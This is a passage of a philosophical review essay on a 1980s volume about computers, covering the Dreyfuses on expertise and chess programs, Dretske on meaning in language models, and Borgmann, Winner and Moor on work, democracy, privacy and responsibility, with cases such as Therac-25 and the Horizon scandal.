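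Earl MacCormac discussed the computer as a metaphor for the mind. His 1985 book, which West and Travis draw on in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence* (1991), describes how a suggestive metaphor can turn into a literal statement, either because research keeps finding similarities or merely because people keep repeating the metaphor. MacCormac warned that scientists who forget the metaphors behind their theories create myths. West and Travis also quote an opposing view from Zenon Pylyshyn, who wanted psychologists to take computation literally because a literal theory rules out more possibilities, whereas someone who says only that the mind is like a computer can drop the comparison whenever it becomes inconvenient.

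Pylyshyn is right about that, but the evidence has to come first. Feigenbaum's word "compiled", for example, implies that the expert's rules are still there, which is what he needed to prove. When programmers compile a program, its instructions survive in translated form.

Heinrich Beck was more concerned with freedom. *Bio-social cybernetic determination* (Beck, 1986), as its full title indicates, contrasts the cybernetic control of people, both biological and social, with "responsible freedom". In *Technik zwischen Sinn und Widersinn*, Beck describes technology in general as leaving human existence hanging between perfection and ruin. The choice in the 1986 title may be less stark than it looks, because people whose behaviour depends on feedback can still act for reasons and be responsible for what they do.

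### Chess and the Dreyfuses' forecast

In their revision, the Dreyfuses predicted that by the end of the century researchers would give up trying to make computers intelligent with rules and features. Soon afterwards, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess, one of the Dreyfuses' two main examples of expertise. Brey, who counts Deep Blue as symbolic AI, admits that this seems to refute the claim that such programs can't reach expert level. He doubts that the result applies to medicine or economics, because chess has fixed rules and, for practical purposes, a finite number of moves to search. That is reasonable, but it gives up the general claim. The victory did not refute the Dreyfuses' account of how people play, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does.

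Later programs came closer to the Dreyfuses' account of expertise. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played millions of games against itself and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, but it still searched ahead. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network on ten million games, using Stockfish's scores for the moves. In fast online games against people, this network reached a grandmaster's rating without looking ahead. It goes straight from a position to a move, as the Dreyfuses say an expert does. As of late 2026, no human player has a realistic chance in a match against the best chess programs.

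The Dreyfuses were therefore right that a player can learn more from cases than from experts' rules. In their account, a competent player feels mistakes in the pit of the stomach, and such feelings drive further progress. If they thought that learning from cases requires this emotional involvement, they were wrong, because AlphaZero improved using a number that recorded whether it had won, drawn or lost.

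Hubert Dreyfus preferred neural networks, whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience, to programs made of rules. But Brey reports that Dreyfus expected them to fail at common sense too, because a network would apparently need the complexity of a brain, a humanlike body and something like a human upbringing to judge which past experiences bear on a new situation. Language models, which have no body or human upbringing, have since learned from text to answer many everyday questions that rule-based programs could not. This is strong evidence against the need for a body, at least for tasks done in words.

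Schuering and Schmid nevertheless conclude that AI has not disproved Dreyfus. They acknowledge that computers now solve some text and image tasks at a human level, and that systems which combine learning with rules come close to showing common sense and moral reasoning. But they say such machines predict what they should do without knowing what they are doing. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but no improvement could answer this objection, because it is about whether machines understand what they do, not how well they do it. The Dreyfuses' claim about expert systems was bolder, since a good enough program could refute it.

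### What words mean to a language model

Dretske at least specifies what understanding would involve. A language model trained only on text has had no direct exposure to dogs. It has learned how the word "dog" occurs among other words, in sentences that people wrote partly because of what dogs are like. In the doorbell passage that Beckermann quotes, Dretske allows exposure to a correlation to be direct or indirect. A child can learn from a book what a siren means, and training on text may count as indirect exposure of the same kind. If it does, facts about dogs help explain how the model uses the word, and the model comes close to meeting both of Dretske's conditions.

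Hauser and Rapaport disagree about whether computers are comparable to people who lack a sense. Hauser argues that someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. He thinks it absurd to say that most of the words in the books of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, meant little or nothing to her. Rapaport answers that Keller still had touch. A model trained only on text lacks even that, but one that also takes in pictures or sound has some contact with the things its words describe. Under Dretske's 1985 conditions, there is a stronger case that such a model means something by "dog" than that a calculator means anything by "12".

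Dretske may also use "relevance" in his 1986 paper to mean that understanding requires having something at stake. A petrol gauge matters to a driver because an empty tank would leave her stranded, whereas a model that is wrong about dogs loses nothing, unless a worse training score counts as a loss. On this reading, no improvement in what computers can do would refute Dretske's thesis. But the requirement seems too strict for people, since a bored pupil who doesn't care what 7 and 5 make can still understand that they make 12.

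## Work, politics, privacy and responsibility

The third part of the volume is about effects that computers can have whether or not they understand anything, such as taking over a clerk's work. Its contributors disagree about whether computers change society in kind or continue an older pattern. Borgmann (1986) takes the firmest position in *Philosophical Reflections on the Microelectronic Revolution*, arguing that the microelectronic revolution is "not revolutionary at all" and only intensifies tendencies that are two centuries old.

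### Work and leisure

Borgmann thinks modern technology divides life into labour, in which people build and maintain machinery, and leisure, in which they consume what the machinery supplies. He expects automation to eliminate much degrading work and make people more affluent, but also to make their leisure even more distracted and passive.

Borgmann had worked out the underlying theory in a 1984 book. *Devices of Engagement* (Verbeek, 2002) explains it with the example of heating. A family with a hearth had to chop wood and clean the grate, and then sat round the fire together, whereas a family with central heating adjusts a thermostat. Background machinery supplies warmth as a commodity, and nobody in the house needs to know how. Borgmann calls this pattern the "device paradigm". As a counterweight, he recommends "focal practices" that demand a person's full attention, such as running,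 rather than a return to chopping wood.

Verbeek objects that Borgmann uses "engagement" in two senses. Chopping wood engaged people because it was hard work, whereas playing the piano engages them because it means something to them. People drew water from a well because they needed water, so a tap spares them effort without taking away anything they valued for its own sake. A car can't replace running either, because people don't run to get somewhere. Devices could still displace focal practices if people came to approach everything as consumers, but Verbeek doubts this attitude is as common as Borgmann suggests.

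Verbeek is right about the two senses, and computers fit Borgmann's picture less well than television does. Langdon Winner, another contributor, described how his wife took seven teenage girls by van to tour East Coast colleges. The van was very quiet because each girl was listening to her own Walkman. Winner saw the same isolation in video arcades, but he noticed that the players were completely absorbed. Such absorption is hardly passive, although Borgmann could still call it distraction.

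The two men also disagreed about work. Winner cited American labour statistics to argue that most new jobs would be badly paid service jobs for janitors, hospital orderlies and fast-food workers, while robots and software took over factory and office tasks. A recent finding supports his view. Using American payroll records, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The exposed occupations included software development, which few people would call degrading, so automation evidently doesn't start with the worst jobs. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable change in earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark.

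The affluence Borgmann discusses also has to reach people who lose their jobs. In *Microelectronics and Workers' Rights*, Byrne (1986) describes how microelectronics and robotics tend to increase unemployment and compares how Western European countries and the United States deal with it. He concludes that a social philosophy of technology must acknowledge workers' rights.

### Moor on what is new about computers

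James Moor, a Dartmouth philosopher who was not in the volume, directly answered the claim that computers are nothing new. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) defines computer ethics as analyzing the nature and social impact of computer technology, and formulating and justifying policies for its ethical use. A typical problem arises from a "policy vacuum", where computers let people do something new and either no rules cover it or the existing rules seem inadequate.

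Often there is a conceptual vacuum as well. A legislature that wants to protect computer programs must first decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright would cover; a process, which a patent would cover; or an idea that nobody can own. The theft of an office computer raises no such difficulty, so Moor leaves that case to ordinary ethics.

Moor thinks computers are revolutionary because they are "logically malleable", though he concedes that advertisers use the word "revolutionary" even for a dripless pouring spout. A boiler only heats, but people can program a computer to do any task they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. A computer's internal states can also stand for anything, and Dretske used this fact to deny that a calculator adds.

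Moor expects the change to come in two stages, as in the Industrial Revolution. People first ask how well a computer does a familiar job, and later, when it has become part of the job, they ask what the job is. His example is the American presidential election of 1984, when television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Besides asking how efficiently computers count votes, Americans now had to ask whether an election is fair if some voters know the projected result before they vote.

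This gives a usable test of whether computers change society in kind, because one can apply it separately to elections, money or schooling. It doesn't entirely refute Borgmann, because factories had already changed what work was, and on Moor's own analogy the computer's effect on work may be a late stage of that change. Moor's case is stronger where no suitable rule existed from the industrial age, as with the ownership of programs.

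Moor's approach is also more practical than Borgmann's. The device paradigm might give a family a reason to cook together, but it won't help a legislator decide whether to allow software patents. But Winner's work suggests a weakness in Moor's approach. Moor asks what "we" should do in a policy vacuum, while Winner observed that private firms with narrow economic motives were already making the important decisions.

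### Who gains from computers

*Myth Information* (Winner, 1986) opens with J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought "computer power to the people" was essential to a future of informed and involved citizens. Winner also published the argument in his book *The Whale and the Reactor* and in a magazine article, *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984), where he defines "mythinformation" as the almost religious conviction that widespread computers and access to electronic information will automatically produce a better world.

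Winner finds four assumptions behind political optimism about computers, namely that people are short of information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information makes society more democratic and equal. Against the first two, he points out that the US Army had to reject many recruits who could not read its manuals. They had plenty of information about the world but lacked the education to use it. (Ropohl's "relevance gap" suggests a similar worry.) Knowledge can give some power, as when a citrus farmer who expects frost protects the crop, but people are often well informed and still helpless. Winner holds that democracy rests on the people's right and capacity to govern themselves, and on their willingness to meet and act together.

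Cheap personal computers do not change this, because large organisations have computers too. Winner compares a citizen using a personal computer against the National Security Agency to someone using a hang glider against the US Air Force. He expected any computer revolution to be conservative, with transnational corporations, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces benefiting most. He cites *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger and colleagues, as evidence that powerful groups usually adapt computers to keep control.

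Some of the people Winner quotes claim less than he attributes to them. Licklider calls computers essential to an involved citizenry, which makes them necessary but not sufficient. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, who wrote about computer networks in 1978, say that such systems "can be used" to make lives richer and freer. Winner's objection to the word "automatically" doesn't refute either claim. He grants that a computerised society could be democratic and equal if people made concerted efforts to remove the obstacles. This is compatible with Lenk's argument that technocracy is not inevitable. Winner replies that the enthusiasts seldom propose such efforts, which is a good criticism of them but not of computers.

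Winner also feared that citizens would log on and send back instant responses instead of meeting in person. But in Egypt in January 2011, activists used Facebook to call people into the streets, and the president resigned within three weeks. In 2013 the army removed his elected successor. Computers had helped people assemble, which Winner had not expected, but the army ended up in power, and it was the kind of organisation he had expected to gain.

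Winner's warning about surveillance has lasted better. When people bank, shop and write letters electronically, they leave "digitized footprints" that others can match and correlate. He thought that people might then avoid political activity as a precaution, and imagined a citizen boasting, "I'm not involved in anything a computer would find the least bit interesting." This can happen without anyone misusing the data. In *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a review of the second edition of Winner's book, Loeb credits him with warning about Facebook before it existed.

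### A society without privacy

In *Privacy as an Ethical Problem in the Computer Society* (1986), Wolfgang Schirmacher agrees that computers will do away with privacy and welcomes this. He argues that privacy is not the absolute value people often take it to be, and that its destruction will create a more humane society.

This was a provocative argument for a German to make at the time. In April 1983, five months before the New York conference, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had halted a national census after public protests. In December it ruled that people have a right to decide how others use their personal data. Much like Winner, it reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at a meeting may stay away.

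Even if privacy is not an absolute value, people may not be better off without it. Schirmacher also needs to show that privacy does harm. The American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom had discussed one possible harm in the 1970s, that people feel ashamed of certain thoughts and acts partly because everyone hides them. If people could see how common these were, they would have less to fear from exposure. This is plausible for some things, such as mental illness, which many people now discuss openly.

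In *Privacy and the Computer*, Introna replies that privacy is the foundation of human autonomy in social relationships, and that transparency, which Wasserstrom advocated, is a useless concept without it. An ordinary case supports him. If a woman's doctor, sister and employer could each hear what she told the others, she would probably tell all three only what she was willing to tell her employer, and her doctor would know less about her.

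Some evidence suggests that people do react this way. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth, even though reading them was legal, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Schirmacher could reply that the National Security Agency watched people who could not watch it back, and that a society in which everyone was visible would be different.

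But so far computers have mostly produced one-sided visibility. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default. Users get no comparable view of the companies. Mutual exposure would not be enough anyway. An employer and an employee who knew everything about each other would still not be equals, because the employer could dismiss the employee over what was revealed. Schirmacher's humane society would first need to remove such differences in power, and nothing about computers makes that likely.

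### Who is to blame for bad data

Walther Zimmerli asks in his chapter who is to blame for "data pollution", by which he means all the "contaminations" and "distortions" that can result from working with data. Mori, Francey and Mettler, in *Data pollution*, trace the term back to this chapter. They distinguish pollution of data, which was Zimmerli's subject, from pollution by data. Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, is concerned with pollution by data. He compares digital information to carbon fuel, whose emissions harm the public as well as the people who buy and sell it. The older meaning has since returned in a new form, because training language models on the output of earlier models can make the new ones worse. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, suggest that people might have a right to clean human data.

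Zimmerli found it hard to assign blame for a program with many authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three usual conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome: the person helped to cause it, could have foreseen it, and acted freely. The case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, illustrates how computers complicate the first two. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and careless investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she had learned to ignore them. Many people could have acted differently, but investigators found it hard to blame any one of them.

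Zimmerli (1991) still calls individual responsibility the basis of an ethics of technology and science in the title of a German essay, *Verantwortung des Individuums*. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, challenges this. He thinks that when a harm is simply the sum of many people's wrong acts, sharing out the blame is difficult in practice but not in principle. But a network of people and programs can also do harm through acts that are each morally neutral. In such cases he would by default hold everyone who contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended. He takes the idea from strict liability in law. A tiger's keeper, for example, must pay for the damage the tiger does even if the keeper was careful.

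Floridi's rule gives everyone in a network a reason to look out for trouble. But it seems an unfair way to assign blame, since a programmer who wrote sound code would be as responsible as anyone else. It also isn't needed to assign blame in some of the worst cases. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches. In July 2025 a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data were always accurate.

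It may be impossible to say which of Horizon's many programmers caused a particular false shortfall, but it is much easier to identify who kept quiet about the errors while prosecutions continued. Even in a large system, individuals are still responsible at least when they learn that the data are wrong and carry on. Mitcham's chapter on incontinence, or acting against one's better judgment, is more relevant to these people than the problem of many programmers is.

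The same questions arise when a computer helps to diagnose a patient, the subject of Nathaniel Laor and Joseph Agassi's chapter. This use of computers was still mostly a prospect when they wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) reported that few programs, if any, were actively advising doctors, even after successful tests of systems like MYCIN. In *The Computer Revolution in Medicine*, in a later book, Laor and Agassi (1990) wrote that most medical computers were on the receptionist's desk, but still thought that computers had brought about a "quiet revolution" that was extremely beneficial and potentially worrying.

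### Machines beyond human control

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people use a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. The abstracts of Borgmann's, Byrne's and Schirmacher's chapters contain no similar warning. The chapters may mention the problem in passing, but machines escaping human control were evidently not the main concern of any of the three.

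In *Information Technology and the Technological System*, Daniel Cérézuelle (1986) argues that information technology made the contemporary technological system possible, but that the complete knowledge and control it is meant to provide are an illusion. He therefore expects more crises between technological systems, and between the whole system and nature or society. One example would be a power grid failure that spreads to the railways and hospitals that depend on the grid. People lose control in such a crisis, even if no machine pursues a goal of its own, because they overestimated how well they understood the system.

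Winner had already written a book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), on the idea of technology out of control in political thought. In his essay on computers, he mentions forecasts that artificial intelligence will guide the computer revolution. He replies that something more familiar, "the absent mind", influences its present course. By this he means that societies let technical improvements reshape their institutions without debating the results.

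Moor discussed the more immediate danger of trusting computers with calculations too large for anybody to check. By 1985 armed forces were using computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons, when there might be no time to confirm a computer's assessment. Yet Moor thought that deciding without computers could be even more dangerous. He asked what policy should govern such trust but did not propose one. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an advanced automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two American warships nearby had identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.
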